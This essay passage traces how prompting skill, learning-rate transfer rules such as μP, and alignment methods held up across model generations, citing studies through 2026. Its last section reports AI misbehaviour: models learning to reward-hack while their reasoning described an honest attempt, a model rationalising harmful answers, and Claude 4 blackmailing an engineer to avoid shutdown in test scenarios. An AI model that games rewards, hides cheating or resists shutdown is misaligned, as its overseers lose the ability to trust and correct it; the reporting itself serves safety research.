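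The people whose judgement proved most accurate in these cases had doubts they could not fully derive from theory. Condron disliked the narrow deck. David Glenn, the federal field engineer at Tacoma, refused to approve the finished bridge because of what he called faults in the design, but his superiors overruled him. These examples are only limited evidence for trusting practical judgement, because Eldridge also had long practical experience and told the newspapers that the bouncing was harmless.

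Ogle's approach is easier to copy than Condron's unease. He wanted to know the largest yield possible, and kept the aircraft far enough away for that. Applying his approach to the inequality would mean giving a range of crossover points with a justified worst case, instead of the single figure of 54,500. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues give no measured value for either gap in a real model, so nobody can calculate such a range from their argument. The argument is also harder to test than the theoretical rule for adjusting training settings to a network's width, which developers can check on their next model.

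## Whether prompting skill survived from one model generation to the next

Prompting means choosing the text that a language model receives so that it does a task well. Its transfer is convenient to study because a researcher can give the same prompt to an old model and a new one and compare the scores. Prompting is also easy to practice, since a trial usually takes seconds or minutes, a bad answer in a test does no harm, and many tasks have a known right answer.

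Most published techniques are simple. A prompt writer can put a few worked examples in the prompt, ask the model to reason step by step before answering, or set detailed rules about what it may and may not do. She can also run the same question several times and take the most common answer.

### Taking Medprompt apart

In 2023 a Microsoft team combined several of these techniques in Medprompt, a procedure for answering medical exam questions. For each question, Medprompt found similar solved ones and added them to the prompt as examples, with step-by-step reasoning that GPT-4 had written. It then ran the question several times with the answer options in different orders and took a majority vote. On MedQA, a test of 1,273 questions, GPT-4 Turbo got 90.2 per cent with Medprompt and 81.4 per cent with five ordinary examples.

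A year later, members of the same team tested o1-preview, an early reasoning model. *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) reported that o1-preview scored 96.0 per cent on MedQA with a plain prompt and cost less to run than GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt. It probably hadn't just memorised the answers, since it also scored 98.2 per cent on a Japanese medical exam held after its training data ended. GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt scored 92.7 per cent on that exam.

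The team then tested Medprompt's parts separately on the new model, o1-preview. Adding five examples lowered the model's MedQA score, and asking for step-by-step reasoning was unnecessary with a reasoning model. But voting still raised the score on every benchmark.

There is a simple mathematical reason for voting to survive. If each run is right 80 per cent of the time and the runs are independent, a majority of five runs is right with probability

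10(0.8)³(0.2)² + 5(0.8)⁴(0.2) + (0.8)⁵ ≈ 0.94.

Voting can help any model, old or new, as long as it doesn't make the same mistake on every run. The case for worked examples was mostly that they had raised scores on earlier models, which gave no reason to expect that they might lower scores on this one.

### Three pairs of models

Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, compared an older and a newer model from each of three families. The models wrote Python functions based on real software projects, and the researchers ran each function against a set of tests. They tested a plain prompt and four others. One had two worked examples, one asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one asked the model to express its reasoning steps as code. The fourth, a "contrastive" prompt, combined correct worked examples with deliberately scrambled explanations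 labelled as wrong.

Each model attempted 195 usable tasks three times with each prompt. The table, calculated from the study's counts, shows the average number of functions that passed with the plain prompt and how many more or fewer passed with each of the other prompts.

| Model | Plain prompt | Worked examples | Step by step | Reasoning as code | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 72.0 | −4.0 | −2.3 | +0.3 | −3.7 |
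| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.7 | +1.7 | −1.0 | −1.3 | +4.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 67.7 | +7.3 | +6.7 | +5.3 | +4.3 |
| Mistral Large | 79.3 | +9.3 | −3.0 | −3.3 | +9.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.7 | +8.3 | −1.0 | −6.0 | +6.7 |
| GPT-4o | 82.7 | +2.3 | −1.7 | −2.7 | +7.7 |

Rudyk and colleagues conclude that the change in benefit from prompting techniques between generations differs by model family, with the newer GPT model gaining less from them while Qwen models continue to benefit. They are right about GPT, but worked examples made the older Qwen model worse and the newer one slightly better, so if anything Qwen started to benefit from that technique with the new generation rather than continuing to. The contrastive prompt helped the newer model more than the older one in all three families, including GPT.

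The clearest reversal is in the Mistral pair, where asking for step-by-step reasoning helped the older model but hurt Mistral Large. Mistral Large is also much bigger, with about 123 billion parameters to the older model's 7 billion, so the difference in size may explain the reversal as well as the difference in generation does.

Many of the smaller differences could be noise. With the same plain prompt, Qwen2.5 passed 69 functions in one run and 75 in another. Even the decline of worked examples in the GPT family is doubtful. The study partly repeated earlier work by Khojah and colleagues, who had also tested GPT-4o on the same 195 tasks. In their tests, worked examples raised GPT-4o's pass rate from 47.7 to 51.6 per cent, a gain of nearly eight functions. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained about as much in the newer study, so worked examples may help GPT-4o as much as they helped the older model.

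### The same rules on three OpenAI models

Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, used school mathematics problems to compare detailed rules with a plain prompt and a simple request to think step by step. The rules described the model as a pure mathematical reasoning engine and required it to use only the numbers and relationships in the problem, with no outside common sense.

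| Prompt | gpt-4o-mini, 100 problems | gpt-4o, 100 problems | gpt-5, 100 problems | gpt-5, 1,317 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 86% | 88% | 97% | 94.00% |
| Step by step | 91% | 93% | 99% | 96.36% |
| Detailed rules | 93% | 97% | 97% | 94.00% |

The rules worked best on the two older models, but the simpler request worked better on gpt-5. Khan calls this a "Prompting Inversion" and thinks the rules stop weaker models from making unjustified assumptions but make a stronger one too literal. In one problem, Ben's phone is "two times older" than Suzy's, which is one year old. Under the rules, gpt-5 added two years to the age of Suzy's phone and concluded that Ben's was three years old, though most people would take the phrase to mean it was two years old.

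The paper's title overstates its results. On the full set of problems, asking gpt-5 to think step by step cut its errors from 79 to 48, so prompting still mattered. The rules also did no harm compared with the plain prompt, since both had the same score.

The rules' advantage on gpt-4o is also weaker than it looks. It comes from four problems, and the answer key appears to be wrong on one of them. That problem asks for the next term of 2, 3, 5, 8, 12. The differences are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the natural answer is 17, which the step-by-step prompt gave. Khan counted it as an error and accepted 18, the answer given under the rules. Marking 17 right and 18 wrong would cut the lead to two problems.

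It is unclear which model Khan tested as gpt-5. He gives its version as a preview from October 2024, well before GPT-5 came out. He also reports setting the randomness of its answers to zero, but Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, report that the GPT-5 models did not allow users to change that setting. The inversion is plausible, and developers have since reported similar experiences, but this study alone is weak evidence for it.

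### Harder tasks and more specific advice

When a model already solves 97 problems in 100 with a plain prompt, a prompting technique can add at most three more. Schepanowski and Ling used a harder task, in which a model had to slide eight numbered tiles into order on a three-by-three grid without running code. GPT-5-Thinking, a reasoning model, solved about 8 per cent of 50 puzzles with a plain prompt. It solved 22 per cent with three worked examples, and 30 per cent with examples that demonstrated a simple search method.

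So worked examples helped this reasoning model, although they had hurt o1-preview on medical questions. Anyone who had concluded in 2024 that reasoning models don't need examples would have missed most of the available improvement on these puzzles. But both kinds of example lowered the score of GPT-5-mini, a smaller model of the same generation that also started at about 8 per cent, so a prompt writer would have had to test them on each model to learn whether they helped.

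*Large Language Models' Reasoning Stalls* (McGinness and Baumgartner, 2025) helps explain why asking a model to reason step by step stopped being useful, although later models have overtaken the paper's pessimism about progress. McGinness and Baumgartner gave logic problems to the leading models of December 2023 and August 2024. With a plain prompt, the older GPT-4 usually answered just "True" or "False" and was right 83 per cent of the time. GPT-4o wrote about 300 tokens (words or pieces of words) without being asked and was right 93 per cent of the time. Asking it to reason step by step left its score at 93 per cent, presumably because it was already doing so. Llama 3.1, from the same period, wrote less by default, and the request raised its score from 73 to 86 per cent.

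More specific advice could still help where the general request did not. Claude 3 Opus got 83 per cent with a plain prompt, 84 per cent when asked to reason step by step, and 97 per cent when the researchers taught it to start from the given facts and work forward to the answer.

### What developers now tell people to delete

AI companies publish prompting advice with many of their new models. They have an interest in making each model look easy to use, and they rarely publish the measurements behind the advice, but they see many prompts fail. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide*, old prompts often spell out every step because earlier models needed more help to stay on track, but on GPT-5.5 this can narrow the model's search or make its answers mechanical. OpenAI advises people to describe the result they want and to use words like "always" and "never" only for rules without exceptions.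 It also suggests deleting the current date from prompts, since the model already has it.

Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports a larger cut. For its newest models, the company removed more than 80 per cent of the standing instructions in Claude Code, its coding agent, and found no measurable loss on its coding tests. One old instruction limited code comments to a single short line. Anthropic replaced it with an instruction to match the comments in the surrounding code.

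This is good evidence that most of those instructions no longer improved ordinary coding, but weaker evidence that they were all unnecessary. Anthropic had written some of its early guidance to prevent rare disasters, such as the agent deleting files, and an average test score might not change if these became slightly more common.

Not all of the advice favours shorter prompts. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* warns that GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to stop and ask a question, and supplies new instructions telling it to carry on. The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back* reports that OpenAI's recommended prompt structure again includes telling a model what role to play, which people had dismissed as outdated. Anthropic now thinks that examples of how to use a tool restrict its newest models, but its *Prompting best practices* still recommends examples as one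 of the most reliable ways to control the format and tone of an answer.

Some old prompting techniques fail obviously on newer models. Developers used to write the first few words of Claude's answer themselves to force it into a certain format, but from the Claude 4.6 models onwards, a request that does this returns an error. The problem is harder to notice with an old instruction to double-check the answer. Claude Opus 5 already checks its work, so the instruction makes it check too much, which takes more time and money. Anthropic advises developers to delete the instruction, but someone who hadn't read the advice could keep paying for the extra checks without knowing why.

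### Which layers of the skill lasted

Many prompting recipes stopped being useful within a year or two, and some became harmful. The habit of testing prompts has lasted much better. Nori and colleagues tested prompts and found that worked examples had stopped helping, and Anthropic tested whether it could delete most of its instructions. Both companies now recommend such testing to their customers. Anthropic tells developers that if a technique is named with a specific model, they should treat it as measured on that model and test it again before using it on another.

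As with RLHF, the method's survival doesn't show that experienced people are better at using it. No study seems to have given experienced prompt writers and beginners the same new model and measured who reached a good prompt first. The studies above compare prompts, which a beginner could copy. When a published recipe stops working, we learn little about its writer's tacit skill, because the writer might see what went wrong within minutes or keep using the old recipe for months.

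Evidence about diagnostic judgement is anecdotal. Anthropic's staff read records of their own work with Claude Code and noticed that a single request could contain conflicting instructions about code comments. The model usually worked out what the user wanted, so a test of its final answers might not have revealed the conflict. Long experience may make people better at noticing such conflicts and seeing that they matter, but a careful newcomer might have done the same here.

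The judgement that people need may also be changing. Anthropic's *A Field Guide to Claude Fable* says, from one person's experience, that Fable is the first model with which the quality of the work depends mainly on how well the user can clarify what is still unknown about the task. If others find the same, knowing the job well could matter more than knowing the model's quirks. A good engineer who had never written a prompt might then do better than a prompting specialist who knew little engineering.

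An expert's advantage could shrink even if all her skill transferred, because a newer model may leave less for prompting to improve. On MedQA, GPT-4 Turbo scored nearly nine points higher with Medprompt than with ordinary examples. With a plain prompt, o1-preview was only four points short of a perfect score, and some of those points were probably out of reach because the test contains faulty questions. Both companies also offer tools that update old prompts automatically, which give beginners some of the expert's knowledge.

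### Whether deep practice is worth the effort

Practitioners disagree about whether frequent releases make it pointless to practise with AI tools for years. In an online discussion, one argued that few people do this because the next update could make their skill irrelevant within months. Hardly anyone would spend years learning even a rich AI-based musical instrument, for example, if it might soon be obsolete. Companies therefore build tools that need almost no practice.

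Another participant replied that computer security experts carry a way of thinking from one technology to the next, and that programmers commonly learn a new language or framework every two to four years. Deep skill with AI could be more like these skills than like a violinist's muscle memory. The same participant conceded that better image models might make obsolete a collection of add-ons that people had learned to combine.

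The two sides seem to have different layers of skill in mind. They also talk mostly about how often models change, when it matters at least as much how much skill each change destroys. Suppose someone practises for 100 hours between releases, and a fraction f of all the skill she has built up survives each release. In the long run, her skill just before a release is worth

100 / (1 − f)

hours of practice. If 80 per cent survives, that is 500 hours. If only 20 per cent survives, it is 125, and she is not much better off than someone who started after the last release.

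Now suppose that releases come twice as often but each one changes less, so that 80 per cent of her skill still survives every two releases. She gets 50 hours of practice between releases, and her skill is worth 50 / (1 − √0.8), or about 470 hours of practice, which is only slightly less than before.

Some releases are small in this sense. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* says that prompts written for Fable 5 should work well on Fable 5.1 without changes. Fable 5 was a bigger step, and Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* suggested reconsidering which instructions, tools and safeguards people still needed. Nobody seems to have measured f for a person's skill, but it is probably higher for people Hatano and Inagaki would call adaptive experts than for routine experts.

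## Whether training settings found on small models hold for large ones

A prompt writer can try ten prompts on a new model in an afternoon, but developers can usually afford to train a large model only once, so they have to choose its training settings in advance. They experiment on small models to find good settings, then decide what to change for the large one.

The learning rate is usually the most important setting. It is the size of the steps the optimizer takes as it adjusts the network. The model learns slowly if the rate is too low, but if it is too high, training can diverge, meaning the error shoots up and doesn't recover.

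Under standard practice, the best learning rate changes as a network gets wider, with more units in each layer. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) showed this with simple image classifiers. The best rate changed by roughly a factor of ten between widths of 256 and 8,192, and the narrowest network's best rate made the widest one perform very badly or even diverge. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, reports that the learning rates of GPT-3, LLaMA, Gopher and other well-known models also changed with size, and that developers found them by very expensive manual tuning. Some practitioners tuned each size separately, while others used the same settings for every model they compared.

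### What stays constant as a network widens

Yang, Hu and colleagues proposed rules, called maximal update parametrization (μP), for how a network's starting weights and learning rates should depend on its width. The rules came from a mathematical theory of infinitely wide networks. They are meant to keep the size of each layer's outputs, and the amount by which one training step changes those outputs, roughly constant as width changes.

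The rule for hidden layers, which lie between the input and the output, takes only a few steps to derive. Each unit multiplies n inputs by n weights and adds up the results:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

Suppose that the inputs are all about 1 in size.

1. Before training, the weights are random, so positive and negative terms mostly cancel. A sum of n such terms grows only like √n, and starting weights of about 1/√n keep y at about 1.
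2. A training step changes each weight according to the input it multiplies. The changes therefore tend to line up with the inputs, and their effects add up instead of cancelling. The change in y is about n times the change in a typical weight.
3. Adam, the most common optimizer for language models, rescales the changes so that each weight moves by about the learning rate η, however steep the error surface is. The change in y is then about nη.
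4. To keep nη the same at every width, η has to fall in proportion to 1/n.

Going from width 256 to 8,192 multiplies n by 32. If 0.008 is the best rate for the narrow network, the wide one should use 0.008/32 = 0.00025, which keeps nη at 2.048. If the developer left the rate at 0.008, each step would change y 32 times as much as in the narrow network.

The other layers need their own rules. The embedding layer looks up a list of numbers for each token and doesn't sum across the width, so its learning rate stays at 0.008. Cutting the rate to 0.00025 for the whole network would keep the hidden layers stable but make the embedding layer learn far too slowly.

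μP doesn't say where 0.008 comes from. Somebody still has to find it by trial on the narrow network, and the theory says only how to adjust it for a wider one. But that is exactly what a table of old learning rates can't do.

### From 40 million parameters to 6.7 billion

For their largest test, Yang and colleagues shrank a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 from a width of 4,096 to 256, which left about 40 million parameters. They trained the small model 467 times with random settings, 350 times on 4 billion tokens and 117 times on 16 billion. About a fifth of these runs diverged, which did no harm at that size. The learning rate and the scale of the starting weights made the most difference, so the team left most other settings at their defaults.

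Training cost is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens. With both in billions, the search cost this fraction of the 300-billion-token run on the large model:

0.04 × (350 × 4 + 117 × 16) / (6.7 × 300) ≈ 0.065.

Yang and colleagues tuned the training settings on a small model, then used them to train a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters. The tuning took about 7 per cent as much compute as pretraining the large model. The large model did better than the published GPT-3 of the same size on most tests, and about as well as the published model with 13 billion parameters. Its error on held-out text was 1.98, compared with 2.03 when they retrained the 6.7-billion-parameter model with its original settings.

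Some of the improvement may have nothing to do with μP, because the models compared also differed in other ways. The retrained model used an older form of attention by mistake. The new model diverged repeatedly at first because some numbers were too small for the 16-bit arithmetic that GPT-3 had used, and it finished training only after a switch to 32-bit.

A smaller experiment on German–English translation is better evidence. With the same amount of computing, Yang and colleagues could try 5 settings on the full model or 64 on a version a quarter as wide. They repeated each search 25 times. The median translation score was 35.00 for settings found on the full model and 35.33 for settings transferred from the narrow one. The difference was larger among less successful searches, with 25th-percentile scores of 33.62 and 35.27. Training diverged when they copied settings from the narrow model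 without μP's adjustments.

μP also helped people diagnose faults. In a separate project, a model with 6 billion parameters kept blowing up in the middle of training. Yang and colleagues translated its settings back to a model with 100 million parameters, which blew up too, and they solved the problem by retuning the small model. Someone with a good feel for failing runs could use this method to practise on many small failures instead of waiting for a few large ones.

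### Other explanations for the same result

In a footnote, Yang and colleagues say that their reasoning assumes a width much larger than the training time. Real training usually reverses this, with widths in the thousands and many thousands of steps. Several later teams have studied how this mismatch affects the derivation.

Step 2 assumes that the weight changes line up with the inputs. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) measured this alignment in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* and found that the assumption holds only briefly at the start of training. One reason is that each step averages over a large batch of text, about a million tokens in their experiments. In a simplified model with a batch of B tokens and a network of width n, the other tokens' effect on y is about √(B/n) times as large as the effect of the token being processed. For a million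 tokens and a width of 2,048, that is about 23 times. The other tokens' effects are close to random, so they partly cancel, and a wide network no longer needs the smaller updates that μP prescribes.

They think weight decay is what lets a learning rate found on a small model work on a large one for the rest of training. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, by a fraction ηλ, where λ is another setting. After a while the shrinking balances the growth from training, and the size of each update relative to the weight it changes is then proportional to √(ηλ). In one form of weight decay, developers raise λ by the same factor as they lower η. In the example above, λ would rise from 0.1 to 3.2, so ηλ would be 0.0008 at both widths and the relative updates would be equal. With the ordinary form, λ stays at 0.1 and the wide network's relative updates are smaller by a factor of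 √32, or about 5.7.

The ordinary form agrees with μP's theory, but learning rates transfer poorly on long runs that use it. Several teams had already found by experiment that the other form works better. Kosson and colleagues conclude that μP mostly helps by making the first updates of a wide network unusually gentle. They could sometimes get the same benefit without μP by using a slower, exponential warm-up of the learning rate. A longer linear warm-up was not enough.

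In *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) give a different explanation. They listed four differences between μP and a standard set-up and tested all 16 combinations. Nearly all of μP's advantage came from its higher learning rate for the embedding layer. With that one change, the standard set-up transferred about as well as μP. Their standard set-up already lowered every learning rate in proportion to width, so the result suggests that μP helps mainly by exempting the embedding layer from the 1/n rule. It doesn't count against using that rule for hidden layers.

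The two explanations are not fully consistent. Kalra and Barkeshli found that the most stable set-ups transferred well without any weight decay, and that adding weight decay did not fix an unstable one. They trained each configuration only once, on models of up to about a billion parameters, so further experiments may give different results.

The theory's defenders say people can inspect its stated assumptions, and in this case people did. They found that a correct recommendation rested partly on a wrong reason. Developers who used μP with the better form of weight decay still got good results, but they had learned which form to use from experiments. The true reason matters when something else in the set-up changes, because developers can't rely on the derivation to predict which changes are harmless.

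### Where the rule stops

*Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) reports that the best rate carried over from one model width to another, but that longer training runs needed a lower rate. It corrects for this by dividing the rate by the cube root of the training length, so doubling the length cuts the rate by about 21 per cent.

μP's original derivation doesn't cover depth, the number of layers. Yang and colleagues found that some settings carried over to deeper models in practice, though only for one of the two common layer designs. In *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026), μP worked well on wider image models but not on a much deeper one. *Don't be lazy* (2025) adds a rule for depth, which in effect divides each layer's contribution by the increase in depth, so that a model with four times as many layers gets a quarter as much from each. The study found that learning rates then transferred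 across depth.

A new optimizer can change the rule. For a version of Muon, a newer optimizer, *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) derives a hidden-layer learning rate that falls with the square root of width. Our developer would then go from 0.008 to about 0.0014, and Adam's formula, which gives 0.00025, would be nearly six times too low. But the method used to derive Adam's formula, asking what keeps a layer's changes the same size, still works for the new optimizer.

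Improvements in model design can also make the theory less necessary. In *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026) looked for the blow-up that μP was invented to prevent and did not find it, even with standard settings. Their models used QK-Norm, which rescales the quantities that attention compares. The blow-up reappeared when they left QK-Norm out of the calculation.

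They also compared μP with a rule fitted to experiments. They trained models of four sizes, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, at several learning rates, and found that the best rate was proportional to

N^(−0.22) · D^(−0.35),

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the data therefore cuts the rate by about 22 per cent, which is close to what the cube-root rule gives. They then trained models with 4 and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, and the fitted rule beat μP at both sizes. After a final phase of training on better data, the smaller model scored 43.5 per cent with the fitted rate and 42.2 per cent with μP on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

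This doesn't show that μP's width rule is wrong, because the transferred settings also relied on added rules for training length and, in the larger model, for depth. In practice, though, developers have to combine the width rule with rules like these. Zhou and colleagues also found no benefit from tuning the embedding layer separately. This is hard to reconcile with Kalra and Barkeshli's result unless the difference in design explains it.

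### What large training runs use

Developers of several open models, including Falcon-H1 and Cohere's Command A, have published recipes based on versions of μP. The evidence on closed models is thinner. Kosson and colleagues note that Meta used an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4, that configuration files for xAI's Grok-2 suggest μP, and that OpenAI's report on GPT-4 cites a central paper on μP. These examples don't show what the leading laboratories do now.

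*Let's Scale Step by Step* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Korean company Kakao trained a model with 155 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active for any one token, on 10 trillion tokens. Kakao combined theory with a fitted rule to set the learning rate. It used μP to carry the rate from narrow models to wide ones, and kept the number of layers fixed because transfer across depth is unreliable. To adjust for training length, it measured the best rate on short runs and extended the trend to the full run as a straight line on a logarithmic plot. The short runs used about a hundredth as much compute as the final one.

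Training was stable and the model performed well. But Kim and colleagues didn't train the full model at other learning rates, so nobody knows how close their predicted rate was to the best one. Such a rule is useful because full-size training runs are expensive, which also makes the rule hard to check at full size.

Other developers rely more on measurement. The team behind the open *K2-Horizon* models (2026) tried a range of learning rates on models of different sizes and used the fitted relationship to choose the rest. For models with many specialised parts, only a few of which are active at a time, the results were noisy but supported starting from the same learning rate as the number of parts grew. Developers still seem to choose batch size largely by craft. *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules* (2026) surveys recent open models and finds that most were trained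 with a batch size that increased in steps set by rule of thumb.

### How to divide computing between size and data

Fitted rules can go wrong too, and the best-known case concerns a bigger decision than the learning rate. With a fixed amount of computing C, a developer can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. The cost is roughly C = 6ND, and researchers look for the exponent a in

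N ∝ Cᵃ, which makes D ∝ C¹⁻ᵃ.

Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published one answer in 2020, and Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published another in 2022, along with a model called Chinchilla. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) gives the exponent a as about 0.88 for Kaplan and 0.50 for Hoffmann. People often quote 0.73 for Kaplan, which includes an adjustment for batch size. With 100 times as much computing, a developer using the 0.88 exponent would train a model 58 times as large on only 1.7 times as much text, while one using 0.50 would increase both tenfold.

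Both teams had fitted their rules to many small models, so one of the fits had to be misleading. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian and colleagues (2024) reproduced the figure of 0.88, then brought it to about 0.50 by correcting three problems: Kaplan's team had left the last layer out of its compute counts, used the same warm-up for every model, and not tuned the optimizer separately for each size. The warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually to its full value, took about 1.57 billion tokens. At Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, a model with fewer than about 79 million parameters would finish training before the warm-up ended. Small models therefore needed extra text to do well, which made the best model size seem to grow faster with compute than it does.

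*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) traces much of the gap between the two laws to Kaplan's team leaving the embedding layer out of its parameter counts. That layer holds a large share of a small model's parameters but a tiny share of a large one's. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a model with 6 layers and a width of 512 has about 26 million parameters in the embedding layer and 19 million elsewhere. A model with 64 layers and a width of 8,192 has about 0.4 billion in the embedding layer and 51.5 billion elsewhere. The second model is about 1,170 times as large as the first if all parameters are counted, but about 2,730 times as large if the embedding layer is left out.

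So the 2020 rule was wrong partly because of bookkeeping errors and partly because some of the small models it was based on had the wrong settings for their size. A straight line fitted the small models well, but the error carried over when the line was extended to much larger budgets. Better tuning of the small models would have produced a better rule for large ones.

Hoffmann's advice has held up for the question it was meant to answer. One of the three methods in the 2022 paper gave a different result from the other two, which other researchers later traced to a fitting error and rounding. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) altered the original analysis in various ways and found that the advice still held.

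Many developers nevertheless ignore the ratio of 20 on purpose. It still gives the best model for a fixed training cost, but a company that will answer billions of requests also cares about the cost of running the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, nearly a hundred times Chinchilla's ratio.

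The best ratio may also depend on the design. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) compared three designs and fitted the rule separately for each, using models of seven sizes and five ratios of data to parameters. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) finds that a rule that includes batch size can yield quite different model sizes from those given by Chinchilla's rule. Developers therefore still fit a rule to small models, but they no longer assume that the best ratio is always 20.

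### Growth within one design

Settings found on small models can generally hold for much larger ones if developers adjust them by the right rule and keep the design, the optimizer and the kind of data the same. Theory and measurement both contributed to this success. But it covers growth in size, which is not by itself a change in kind, and even a new version of the same product often has a new design. For example, *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* describes how the Chinese company Moonshot changed both the attention mechanism and the connections between layers from one version of its Kimi model to the next.

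A change in training method can make small models useless for finding a large model's settings. When a model learns to predict text, every token gives some feedback, however small the model is. In the reinforcement learning used for reasoning models, a model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail. Suppose a small model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts. If it gets eight attempts, all eight will fail 99.2 per cent of the time. A larger model that solves the same problem half the time would learn from it at almost every step, but developers could hardly have used the small model to find the best settings for the larger one.

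It is harder still to test whether settings carry over when the relation between a system and its operators changes. All these studies compare models by their error in predicting text or by tests with known answers, which a computer can score equally well at any model size. There is no such score for whether a model is honest with people who know less than it does.

Yang and colleagues also noticed that the best learning rate evidently settles at a much smaller width than the network's abilities do, and they could not explain why. A narrow network is useful for tuning only if its best learning rate is already close to the wide network's, yet it must still be much worse at the task, or nobody would bother to train the wide one. Developers are lucky that the learning rate settles early, but whether a model would deceive its operators depends on what it can do and how it does it, and a small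 model doesn't reproduce either.

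## Whether alignment methods held as language models changed

Since the release of ChatGPT, language models have changed in kind twice, first to reasoning models and then to agents. Developers kept using their alignment methods through both changes and often measured how well the methods still worked. The measurements mostly cover the methods rather than the people using them, but they include some record of how soon people noticed a failure and how long they took to fix it.

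### From chat models to reasoning models

RLHF remained in use after the move to reasoning models, as one stage of training among several. It is less clear whether the good behaviour a model learns in alignment training lasts through the long reinforcement learning that teaches it to reason. That seems to depend on what the later training rewards.

In March 2026 OpenAI reported on training models with alignment documents before the later stages of training. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that this raised alignment scores in situations close to the documents, but the gain disappeared in more realistic ones or after reasoning training. Anthropic got a better result with documents about its constitution, a written description of the character it wants its Claude models to have. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found that the gain lasted through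 reinforcement learning. But the researchers had chosen reinforcement learning tasks that reward harmless behaviour, so the later training encouraged the same behaviour as the documents, which is an easier test than training for ability alone.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, ran a much harder test. They taught gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model, a constitution with rules such as avoiding harm, and then rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. Without the constitution, the model's rate of seriously harmful answers rose from 8 to 82 per cent in 60 training steps. Models with the constitution reached 60 per cent in the same time, and by 120 steps they had almost caught up. When the researchers kept rewarding obedience to the constitution on some of the other prompts, the rate still reached 65 per cent.

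The constitution changed how the models reasoned. Before 92 per cent of their harmful answers, the models with the constitution argued that their rules didn't apply, for example because a home-made knife was only a small weapon. The model without it did this for 34 per cent. A model trained without the rule against harm was slowed about as much as the others, so the delay didn't come from that rule in particular.

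The penalty for drifting from the starting model, a familiar setting in RLHF, also had a new side effect that researchers used to setting it would have had no reason to expect. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained open models on programming tasks that allowed reward hacking, which means earning reward by cheating instead of doing the intended task. Without the penalty, the models tended to discuss the cheat in their reasoning. With it, they still learned to cheat, but their reasoning more often described an honest attempt.

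Nobody can yet date a fix for this first change. In November 2026, Khursheed and colleagues wrote that whether alignment training survives further reinforcement learning is an open question.

### From chat to tools

The move to agents has a clearer history. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, released in May 2025, nearly all the safety training consisted of ordinary conversations without tools. This had been enough for models that people mostly used for chat. But Claude 4 sometimes misbehaved badly as an agent in fictional scenarios, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic found the problem because it had begun assessing alignment during training, starting with the Claude 4 family.

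Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the misbehaviour. The safety training might have rewarded the wrong behaviour, habits from other training might have carried over, or the safety training might have left a gap that the model filled from its initial training, including science fiction about dangerous AI. They now think the gap was the main cause. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Another is that further reinforcement learning reduced the misbehaviour, which it shouldn't have done if the training itself were the cause.

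They first tried the obvious remedy, training the model on situations like the test. They generated thousands of dilemmas and trained it on the transcripts in which it behaved well, but this helped surprisingly little.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misaligned behaviour in three test scenarios |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| About as much, with answers that also reason about ethics | about 3% |
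| 85 million tokens of the same kind | about 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users facing dilemmas of their own | about 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewrite to fit the constitution | 19% |

Training on the advice worked as well as 28 times as much training on dilemmas resembling the test, although in the advice examples the user faced the dilemma and the model took no action. In other experiments, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. Even adding descriptions of tools to ordinary chat prompts helped a little, though the model didn't need the tools. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) also found that training on documents could substantially reduce such behaviour, and that two models with identical later training could adopt different values depending on which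 documents they had been trained on first.

Anthropic used training close to the test in two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed almost nobody in the tests, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025 with the broader training. The broader repair therefore took about six months. The team could see that the narrower training worked less well in new situations because it had kept other tests out of the training.

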